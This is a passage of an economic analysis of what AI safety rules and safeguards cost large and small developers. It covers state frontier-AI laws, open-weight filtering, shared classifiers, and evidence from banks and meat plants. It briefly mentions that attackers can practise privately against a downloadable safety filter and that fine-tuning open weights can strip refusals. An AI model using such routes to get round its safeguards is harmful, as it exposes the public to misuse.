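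Audits could cost much more than reports. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires audits. Illinois will require them starting in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the Senate's text, a company that qualifies later has 90 days before the requirement applies. The auditor must understand frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other.

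There may not be many such auditors. An early draft of SB 53 also required audits, but only from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the delay would give a young industry time to grow. If auditors are scarce in 2028, they can charge more, and a company that has just passed $500 million will compete with OpenAI and Google for their time.

How much each developer pays towards its regulator depends on how the state divides the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that large developers in New York will pay "pro rata assessments" towards the office that supervises them. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and supervises five companies. Equal shares would be $2 million each, or 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. If the state instead charged in proportion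 to revenue, a company with 1% of the group's combined revenue would pay $100,000.

### The jump at $500 million

A company that passes a threshold takes on all of the extra duties at once. If they cost K a year, and the company keeps a share m of each additional dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, it needs this much additional revenue to cover them:

Additional revenue = K / m

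If crossing a $500 million revenue threshold adds $3 million a year in audits, reports and fees, a developer with a 50% gross margin needs another $6 million in revenue to pay for them. It is therefore worse off with $503 million in revenue than with $499 million, which might tempt a company with steady sales to postpone some contracts until January. But a company that doubles its revenue every year grows from $500 million to $506 million in about a week, so slowing down to avoid an audit would make little sense.

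The incentive is stronger when the duties are expensive and margins are thin. If a company with MiniMax's gross margin had to run the $50 million safety programme from the earlier examples once it passed the threshold, it would need about $280 million in additional revenue to cover the cost. Even if its revenue doubled every year, it would take about eight months to make up the loss.

A company can't escape the revenue test by splitting up, because the laws count its affiliates' revenue. It can avoid the computing test by stopping a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations, which frees it from all the duties in the table if it has never gone over the limit. The laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the company would have to limit those too. This would probably make its model weaker, which is a large sacrifice to save a few million dollars in compliance costs.

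Among the companies with the full duties, the burden is heaviest for those with revenue just above $500 million. The hypothetical $3 million is 0.6% of revenue for a company at that threshold, but less than 0.01% of what Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. Capped penalties also weigh most on the smallest of these companies. During negotiations over SB 53, the legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that can receive the penalty and a negligible share of Anthropic's.

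Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing developer can become very large before the heavier duties apply to it. Anthropic earned less than $400 million in 2024, so under these rules it would have been exempt from those duties throughout 2025, when it earned nearly $4.6 billion. If MiniMax's revenue kept growing 2.4-fold every six months, it would earn about $400 million in 2026 and $2.3 billion in 2027. It would then not count as large until 2028, even if its models passed the computing threshold.

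Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was only 6–7 months behind the best closed models at cybersecurity. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new laws may then be needed. A California agency must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

### When the public expects more of a large developer

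A large developer may have to be more careful both because of its legal duties and because journalists and the public pay more attention to it. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows mathematically how this attention can make it easier for a new company to enter the market.

One model of market entry has an established company and a newcomer. Every input has one answer that is best for performance and another that is best for safety. Each company labels a share α of its training data with the performance answers and the rest with the safety answers, then fits a linear model to the mixture. A company's reputation suffers if its predictions are on average too far from the safety answers, and the established company has a stricter limit, τ, on that distance. Customers care only about performance, so the newcomer can enter once it performs at least as well as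 the established company.

In the simplest case, the established company has unlimited data and the newcomer has no safety limit at all. Let L be the average squared gap between the two kinds of answer. With unlimited data, the established company's squared distance from the safety answers is α²L, and its squared distance from the performance answers is (1 − α)²L. To perform as well as it can, it raises α until α²L equals τ. This leaves an error of:

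(√L − √τ)²

More data can't reduce this error, because it comes from the safety limit. The newcomer labels everything for performance, and its error falls in proportion to 1/N^ν, where N is the amount of data. Apart from a constant factor, it therefore catches up when:

N = (√L − √τ)^(−2/ν)

Jagadeesan and colleagues use 0.34 for ν, an estimate for language models. If L is 1 and τ is 0.49, the established company's error is 0.09. If the public becomes more tolerant and τ rises to 0.81, the error falls to 0.01, and the newcomer needs about 640 times as much data as before to match it. Stricter scrutiny of the market leader therefore makes entry much easier.

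The newcomer's advantage depends on how much data the leader has. When the leader has little, lack of data limits its performance more than safety does, and the newcomer needs about as much data as the leader. As the leader's data increases, the newcomer's requirement grows only as that amount raised to the power 0.75, so a 16-fold increase for the leader means an 8-fold increase for the newcomer. Eventually the requirement stops growing. Jagadeesan and colleagues caution that the 0.75 growth rate holds only over a limited range.

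A newcomer needs more data if it has a safety limit of its own. Each time the difference between its limit and the leader's halves, the amount of data it needs rises about 8-fold at first and 15-fold or more as the limits get closer. If the limits were equal, no finite amount of data would let the newcomer match a leader with unlimited data.

The model includes no salaries, audits or filters. Its safety cost is a performance tax, and a larger company can't spread a loss of quality over more customers. This makes it a useful counterweight to the earlier calculations, in which size almost always helped with fixed costs. But the result depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI developers:

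- If safety and performance mostly agree, L is small and the leader gives up little. Customers who want a safe product would give the leader an advantage instead.
- A newcomer may face stricter expectations. A bank might forgive a well-known supplier for one bad incident but cancel its contract with a start-up nobody has heard of. If the newcomer has the stricter limit, it bears the performance tax and entry becomes harder.
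- Both companies in the model face the same conflict between safety and performance. A real leader can pay researchers to reduce the conflict, as Anthropic did when it made its filters cheaper and refused fewer harmless requests.
- Data is the only obstacle to entry. A newcomer that escapes public attention still has to pay for chips and engineers.

Lighter scrutiny may help a newcomer get its first customers, but it will end if the newcomer replaces the leader, because journalists will then start to examine its model too.

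The American state laws fit the model only partly, because they demand more documents from large developers but let each company choose how safe its AI model must be. Public pressure probably creates a larger difference in restrictions than these laws do. Such a difference can win users, as when Hugging Face switched to an open Z.ai model in an emergency after commercial models had refused its requests. That single case doesn't establish that newcomers generally benefit.

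### What small developers can copy

A small developer doesn't have to build all of its own safety tools. OpenAI offers its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers for free under a licence that allows commercial use. These classifiers work from written rules, and OpenAI publishes ready-made rules for protecting teenagers, so a developer can copy some rules instead of writing them all.

According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, developers run the models on their own computers or servers, so they still pay for the computation. A developer with heavy traffic would save money by training its own classifier that is cheaper to run.

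At very low volume, the running cost is effectively a fixed cost. A developer that rents one chip at $2 an hour to keep the classifier always available pays about $17,500 a year, even if the chip is idle most of the time. Several small developers could share the chip through a cloud provider.

The guide recommends putting a cheaper classifier in front of gpt-oss-safeguard, as OpenAI does, but the developer has to find or train that classifier separately. The developer also has to decide how many policies to check at once. OpenAI found that accuracy falls slightly with each added policy, but checking ten policies one at a time requires ten passes through the model. Policies of 400–600 tokens seem to work best, so a company with a long rulebook must first spend time shortening it.

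Some safety work cannot be copied at all. A probe works only with the model it was trained on. Each developer also has to test its own model for dangerous abilities, investigate its own incidents and adjust its filters to its own customers, because a filter threshold that suits a homework tutor might block half the work of a security company.

Small companies that all use the same open-weight model are an exception. Their copies produce identical activations as long as nobody changes the weights, so one company could train a probe and the others could use it. Companies that fine-tune the model would have to retest the probe and perhaps retrain it.

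Developers who use the same filter share its weaknesses. Anyone planning an attack can download gpt-oss-safeguard and practise against it privately. Developers can make this harder by keeping their written rules secret, but a method that beats one company's filter may well beat the others.

Copying could also discourage research, because the company that pays for it shares the benefit with rivals. Suppose the two competing firms in the earlier example both run a filter with a 23.7% overhead, and one finds a way to reduce it to 1%. That firm's profit rises by 137% if it keeps the method secret, but by only 68% if it publishes the method and the rival copies it. The smaller gain would still cover a few million dollars of research at a company as large as Anthropic.

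If the rival runs no filter, the firm loses nothing by publishing its cheap filtering method, because the rival has no filtering costs to reduce. The rival might adopt the method, which would raise the rival's costs slightly and help the firm that paid for the research. A developer worried about careless competitors therefore has a commercial reason to publish. SB 53 may strengthen that reason, because a large developer must describe how it approaches "industry-consensus best practices", and a published method is more likely to become one.

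Copying is a greater problem for research that doesn't reduce anyone's costs, such as a new test for biological risks. Every developer can use the test once it exists, so each would rather another company paid for it. Governments or a jointly funded laboratory could pay instead, which would turn a fixed cost for each company into one cost for the whole industry.

### Who pays for filtering an open-weight model

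A developer that publishes its weights pays for filters only on its own service. Suppose people send an open model 10 billion requests a year, 1 billion through the developer and 9 billion through other hosts or on their own computers. At 0.1 cents per request, the developer's filter costs $1 million. Filtering the other 9 billion would cost $9 million. If the other hosts and users filter only a third of those requests, they pay $3 million and 6 billion requests go unfiltered.

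The state laws don't assign this cost to anyone. SB 53 counts a model as deployed when others may copy or modify it, so a developer that releases a frontier model's weights must publish a transparency report. A large developer must include its risk assessments in that report. But a host that only runs a downloaded copy hasn't trained a frontier model, so it isn't a frontier developer and has none of the duties in the table.

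The developer saves on filtering compared with a closed rival, which must filter every request it serves, but it also gives up most of the revenue from copies that others run. If it charges 2 cents per request and inference costs 1 cent, serving those 9 billion requests itself would have earned it $90 million before filtering costs. That is ten times the $9 million it saved on filters, although many of those users would never have paid 2 cents.

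Filters also account for very little of the price difference between open and closed models. If a closed developer charges $100 and has Anthropic's 85% gross margin, its inference costs $15. A filter with a 10% overhead adds about $1.50. Demirer and colleagues estimate that an open model with the same test scores would cost about $10. Removing the filter would therefore close less than 2% of the $90 gap.

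If an open-weight developer filters requests on its own service and another host doesn't, customers can get the same model from that host for less, and the OpenRouter data suggest that some will. The developer can respond by dropping its filter, but that removes a safeguard from the one service it controls.

The better argument that open weights give a developer an advantage is that users can avoid refusals. They can choose an unfiltered host, run the model themselves or fine-tune it to refuse less. Security researchers and novelists may value this freedom far more than a lower price, and the developer gains a good reputation among customers annoyed by a closed rival's refusals. It may later earn money from them through support or newer models. Criminals gain the same freedom, and the harm falls on their victims.

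Publishing a model's weights can also make pre-release safety work more expensive. A closed developer can add a filter or withdraw the model as soon as it discovers a new danger. An open developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so it has to build more of the protection into the weights and test whether fine-tuning removes it. This adds to the cost of each release, and a small developer has fewer sales to spread that cost over. A developer can save money by skipping the work, but other people then bear the risk.

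All the hosts of an unmodified model could share one good probe, so filtering would cost each of them little. A law that required hosts to filter would protect against casual misuse, but it wouldn't stop someone who downloads the weights and rents chips to run them.

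## What other regulated industries show about size and compliance cost

Most real compliance costs are neither purely fixed nor strictly proportional to a firm's size. A simple formula shows where they fall between these extremes:

Compliance spending = A × size^b

Here A is a constant and b measures how fast spending grows with size. The cost is fixed if b is 0 and proportional to size if b is 1. If b is 0.5, a firm four times as large spends twice as much. For two groups of firms, the estimate of b is the logarithm of the ratio of their spending divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes.

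AI developers publish too little about their safety spending to calculate how the burden varies with size, but American banks and meat plants have reported their compliance costs in surveys.

### Community banks

The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016), by Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Neely, uses a survey in which state regulators asked banks what they spent on compliance in 2014. For 469 commercial banks with less than $10 billion in assets, it compares each bank's compliance spending with its noninterest expenses, which are its costs apart from the interest it pays.

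| Bank's assets | Banks | Average compliance spending | Share of noninterest expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 113 | $164,000 | 8.7% |
| $100–250 million | 154 | $269,000 | 5.9% |
| $250–500 million | 121 | $484,000 | 5.3% |
| $500 million–$1 billion | 45 | $764,000 | 4.2% |
| $1–10 billion | 36 | $1,844,000 | 2.9% |

Compliance took up three times as large a share of total expenses at the smallest banks as at the largest. But the cost was far from fixed, since the largest banks spent 11 times as much on it as the smallest. Dividing average compliance spending by its average share of expenses suggests that the largest banks' total expenses were about 34 times as high. If compliance spending is proportional to total expenses raised to the power b, then b is roughly 0.7, and a bank with twice the expenses spent about 60% more on compliance.

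The value of b differs by type of expense:

| Compliance expense | Share of noninterest expenses, smallest banks | Share, largest banks | Approximate b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.5 |
| Accounting and auditing | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.6 |
| Consulting | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.7 |
| Personnel | 5.3% | 1.8% | 0.7 |
| Legal | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |

Data processing came closest to a fixed cost, as one would expect, since a bank needs the software whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred thousand. Legal spending grew almost in proportion to bank size. Personnel made up over 60% of compliance spending in every size group, so how total compliance spending changes with size depends mostly on staff costs.

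There was no sign that large banks spent a smaller share on compliance because they complied less well. The St. Louis Fed checked this against confidential ratings in which supervisors judge how well a bank's managers control risk and follow the law. About 19% of the smallest banks had the top rating, compared with 44% of the largest. Among the smallest banks, those with the top rating spent less on compliance than the others (6.8% of expenses against 9.1%), so higher spending can be a sign of poor management as well as of thoroughness.

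The figures come from the banks themselves, and small banks that want lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate. The gap was also smaller in a later report that combined three years of the survey. According to CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*, compliance averaged nearly 10% of noninterest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets and just over 5% at those with $1–10 billion. (CSBS is the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which runs the survey.)

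Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, analyzed ten years of the survey, which drew 370 to 606 responses a year and asked bankers what percentage of each type of expense went to compliance. The smallest quarter of the banks devoted 11–15.5% of their personnel costs to compliance, depending on the year, and the largest quarter devoted 5.6–9.6%. This gap was statistically significant in all ten years, as were the gaps for data processing, consulting and accounting, though the evidence for accounting was weaker in two of those years. For legal costs, the gap was significant only in 2017.

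The gap between small and large banks was widest in consulting, where compliance accounted for 49–64% of the smallest banks' spending but only 19–30% of the largest banks'. A small bank may have to hire consultants for work that a larger bank's own compliance department does.

None of this shows that compliance costs drove small banks out of business. The number of American banks in Siems's data fell from 5,338 in 2015 to 3,914 in 2024, and in *Too Small to Scale*, Siems and Ross say regulation contributed significantly to the decline. But they acknowledge that the survey shows only a correlation, and that one banker may count as compliance what another counts as ordinary operations. Siems and Ross both work for CSBS, which favours lighter rules for small banks. The smallest banks usually earned a lower return on assets than the largest, but in nine of the ten years they had a wider margin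 between what they earned on loans and what they paid for funds, which may have helped them cover the extra cost.

### Meat and poultry plants

In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture issued a rule to reduce harmful bacteria in meat and poultry. Every plant had to write a plan identifying the points where contamination could occur, monitor those points, correct problems and keep records. Slaughter plants also had to test for E. coli, and plants that slaughtered animals or ground raw meat had to meet limits on Salmonella. The rule imposed both one-off costs, such as planning and new equipment, and work that recurred every year.

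*Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments* (Ollinger, Moore and Chandran, 2004) reports the first national survey of what plants spent to comply. Of the 1,725 plants sent the questionnaire, 996 replied, though some skipped questions about costs. The table gives the average cost in cents per pound for the smallest and largest fifths of plants.

| Type of plant | One-off costs: smallest | One-off costs: largest | Annual costs: smallest | Annual costs: largest |
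|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle slaughter | 5.5 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Hog slaughter | 5.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Poultry slaughter | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Cooked meat, no slaughter | 7.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Raw meat, no slaughter | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Small plants paid more per pound in every row. In cattle slaughter, their one-off costs per pound were six times those of the largest plants, and their annual costs per pound were about three times as high. Ollinger and colleagues call the annual costs "variable", but they weren't true per-unit costs, which would be the same per pound at every plant. The annual costs included the wages of quality-control staff, which a small plant can't easily reduce in proportion to its output.

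The largest cooked-meat plants produced about 25 times as much as the smallest. If compliance costs had been fixed, the largest plants' compliance cost per pound would have been 1/25 of the smallest plants'. It was about a quarter for both types of cost, so b is roughly 0.6. The same calculation puts b between about 0.45 and 0.75 for poultry slaughter and raw meat. These estimates are rough because the output and cost figures don't cover exactly the same plants, but they are similar to the result for banks.

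To comply, large plants also favoured equipment and laboratory testing, while small plants relied on manual cleaning and changes to how they worked. A machine that treats every carcass costs a lot to buy but little per carcass at a busy plant. Buying one resembles Anthropic's decision to invest in research on a cheaper filter.

A plant's planning burden depended on how many types of product it made, as well as how many pounds. Each type needed its own plan, so a small plant with ten specialities had more planning to do than one that made only sausages. Muth, Karns and colleagues (2002), in *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*, learned from 27 interviews that many smaller plants had stopped making seasonal, ethnic and other special products rather than write separate plans for them. The revenue those plants lost doesn't appear in any survey of compliance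 spending. Ollinger and Moore (2009), in *The Direct and Indirect Costs of Food-Safety Regulation*, also conclude that the rule favoured large, specialised plants over small, diversified ones. Small scale may not explain the whole disadvantage, since Hooker, Nayga and Siebert (2002), in *The Impact of HACCP on Costs and Product Exit*, found that very small plants had higher compliance costs even after controlling for scale.

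The department's inspection service expected compliance to cost the industry less than $50 million a year. According to the survey, plants spent about $380 million a year, plus $570 million on long-term investments. The inspection service had counted planning, records, testing and some equipment, but left out the cost of the workers plants had to hire. Those omitted costs were large. The working paper *The Direct and Indirect Costs of Food Safety Regulation* (2008) found that the tasks the rule required were its most expensive component. Even so, the annual cost was less than 1% of the cost of the industry's products.

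### Which plants could raise their prices

The largest plants sell standard products such as boxed beef, and their costs determine the market price. Because their compliance cost per pound was tiny, the price of these products hardly rose. A smaller plant selling the same products had to absorb most of its higher cost, switch to other products or close. The very smallest plants often made products that the largest plants didn't, such as beef cut to order, and might be able to charge 2 or 3 cents more per pound.

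Ollinger and colleagues therefore expected medium-sized plants to face the most pressure, even though the smallest had the highest costs per pound. A plant's ability to raise prices depended on its competitors, as an AI developer's does in the two-firm example. Unlike in that example, every meat plant had to comply, and small plants were at a disadvantage because the same rule cost them more per pound.

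### Did small plants close?

Muth and colleagues compared closures before the rule with closures while plants were adopting it. They used government records on plants that slaughtered at least one animal a week, such as cattle or hogs. A plant counted as closed if it dropped below that level or left federal inspection.

| Size of plant | Closed, 1993–1996 | Closed, 1996–early 2000 | Opened, 1993–1996 | Opened, 1996–early 2000 |
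|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small (under 10 employees or $2.5 million in sales) | 12.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| Small (10 to 500 employees) | 16.4% | 17.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Large (over 500 employees) | 3.4% | 1.6% | 11.9% | 0% |

More very small plants closed in the second period, but more also opened, which is hard to explain if the rule simply made small plants unprofitable. Muth and colleagues attribute the new openings mainly to a strong economy. The second period also seems to have been longer. If the periods lasted three and four years, the annual closure rate rose from about 4.2% to 5% for very small plants and fell from 5.5% to 4.3% for small ones.

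To separate the effect of size from other influences, the researchers used data on 920 plants to estimate how each of several characteristics, including age, local wages and share of the regional market, changed a plant's chance of closing. A very small plant was 35 percentage points more likely to close than an otherwise similar large plant, and a small one was 55 points more likely.

These estimates are much larger than the raw gaps in the table, which are about 18 and 15 points. Only one large plant closed, so the comparison rests on very little information about large plants. The results don't rule out equal effects for small and very small plants. They also can't prove that the rule caused the closures, because every plant had to comply, leaving no unregulated group for comparison.

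Timing is another difficulty. The department gave large plants until January 1998 to put their plans into effect, small plants until January 1999 and very small plants until January 2000. The study ended in early 2000, just after the very small plants' deadline. However, the requirements for cleaning procedures and E. coli tests had applied to all plants since 1997, and some owners may have closed because they expected the remaining requirements.

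In a later study, *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation*, Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007) followed the plants for longer. They found that small and very small meat plants were more likely to close during the adoption period than before it, but less likely afterwards. The rule may have hastened closures that would have happened anyway. Small poultry plants showed little effect during adoption, though the rule may have affected them later. Together, the two results support a temporary effect on some small plants, weaker than the cost figures alone would suggest.

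### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to companies that handle personal data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. After the rule took effect, websites used fewer of these suppliers and were more likely to keep the largest ones, so the market became more concentrated. The overall change had faded by the end of 2018.

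Large suppliers gained here because of their customers' choices, an effect that a survey of compliance budgets would not measure. A website owner who worries about breaking the law may trust a famous supplier more than an unknown one, even if both comply equally well. A bank choosing an AI model might reason the same way.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares how European and American firms used cloud computing before and after the GDPR. It expresses the rule's effect as an increase in the cost of using data. This treats much of the burden as a per-unit cost, because a firm that stores twice as much data pays roughly twice as much extra. If the rule raised the cost of data by 10% and data made up 5% of a firm's costs, total costs would rise by 0.5% whether the firm was small or large. In practice, firms can use less data, and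 the increase may differ between firms.

### Exemptions and weaker enforcement

Two studies of American businesses found a different pattern from the one in banks and meat plants. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) used employees' jobs to estimate the share of firms' wage bills spent on compliance work. That share rose with size among smaller firms and fell among larger ones. *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?* (Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian, 2013) found that larger factories spent more on pollution control, relative to their output, than smaller ones.

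Exemptions can make compliance costs rise and then fall as a share of revenue as firms get larger, even when compliance has a large fixed cost. Suppose a rule costs each firm $100,000 a year plus 1% of revenue, and firms with revenue below $5 million are exempt. A firm with revenue of $1 million pays nothing, but would pay 11% of its revenue without the exemption. A firm at the $5 million threshold pays 3%, one with $50 million pays 1.2%, and one with $500 million pays just over 1%.

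Weak enforcement has a similar effect. An inspector with time for one visit can usually prevent more harm at a large factory than at a small one. If small firms expect few visits, they may do less than the rule requires, and their recorded spending will understate the cost of full compliance. The smallest meat plants seem to have read their obligations narrowly. Muth and colleagues heard in interviews that these plants typically added an hour a day of safety duties to an existing worker's job, often the owner's, while some large plants hired as many as 20 quality-control workers.

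Small firms may therefore spend little because the rule really is cheap for them, or because they are giving the public less protection. Spending figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The bank study is more convincing than most on this point because it also included the supervisors' ratings.

A temporary exemption may permanently reduce a company's compliance costs if it gives the company time to learn from others. The smallest meat plants had two more years than the largest to see how others wrote their safety plans. A small AI developer below a legal threshold can benefit in the same way if leading developers publish their methods before it has to comply.

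### What carries over to AI developers

Staff, systems and paperwork cost small firms a larger share of their budgets, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI. The size of the gap is less certain. In the earlier comparison, a $50 million programme took about 23 times as large a share of MiniMax's 2025 expenses as of Anthropic's. If safety spending instead followed the pattern at banks, with b at 0.7, MiniMax would spend about $5.5 million a year where Anthropic spent $50 million. That would be 1.3% of MiniMax's expenses and 0.5% of Anthropic's, so MiniMax's share would be about two and a half times as large.

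The pattern among banks probably applies better to routine compliance than to work on dangerous capabilities. A bank with fewer customers needs fewer compliance staff because it has fewer accounts to monitor and fewer loans to document. But testing equally capable models for dangerous capabilities costs a small developer about as much as a large one, so b could be close to 0 for that work.

The advantage of size may also shrink among the largest firms. Muth and colleagues cite an earlier study by the economist John Antle, who looked only at the 175 largest meat plants and found that safety costs per pound were similar across plants of different sizes. The St. Louis Fed's sample can't show whether the same is true of the largest banks, because it included only banks with less than $10 billion in assets. OpenAI may have little advantage over Anthropic in fixed costs, even if both have a large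 one over MiniMax.

Three lessons from the meat industry seem especially relevant. Medium-sized AI developers that sell interchangeable models may face more pressure than small, specialized ones, because the largest developers' costs influence the market price. A small developer with several kinds of model has to test each one, just as a small plant had to write a plan for each type of product. And an official estimate that counts mainly paperwork can miss most of the cost, which is a reason to be wary of the 333 hours that officials expected for the proposed federal reporting rule.

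The evidence on per-unit costs is much weaker. Neither the bank survey nor the meat survey isolates a cost like running a filter on every request. Banks' legal spending grew in proportion to their size, but it was a tiny part of the total, and legal work is a poor model for computation. The GDPR study comes closest, because a firm's use of data resembles a developer's use of computing power. The economic argument that higher volume doesn't reduce a per-unit cost is therefore stronger than the direct evidence from these industries.

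Of these findings, the closure rates apply least to AI. Slaughterhouses must cover their costs from sales, while many AI developers spend several times their revenue and depend on investors. There are also too few leading AI developers to estimate closure rates statistically. Even with 64 large plants, the meat study couldn't measure their risk of closing precisely, because only one of them closed.

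Technology also changes faster in AI than in meatpacking or banking. A meat plant could use the same cleaning procedures for years, and small banks devoted between 11% and 15.5% of their personnel costs to compliance throughout a decade. Anthropic cut the overhead of its filters from 23.7% to about 1% in a year. An estimate of which safety costs burden small developers could be out of date before economists have enough data to test it.

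Most of these rules were mandatory, whereas much of AI safety spending is voluntary. Meat plants also spent $360 million on long-term food safety investments beyond what the rule required. Large buyers such as McDonald's demanded safe meat from their suppliers because an outbreak would drive away their own customers. Sara Lee lost over $200 million in sales when investigators linked one of its plants to contaminated frankfurters that killed at least 15 people. AI developers have less reason to prevent harm to third parties, especially when nobody can establish which model a criminal used.
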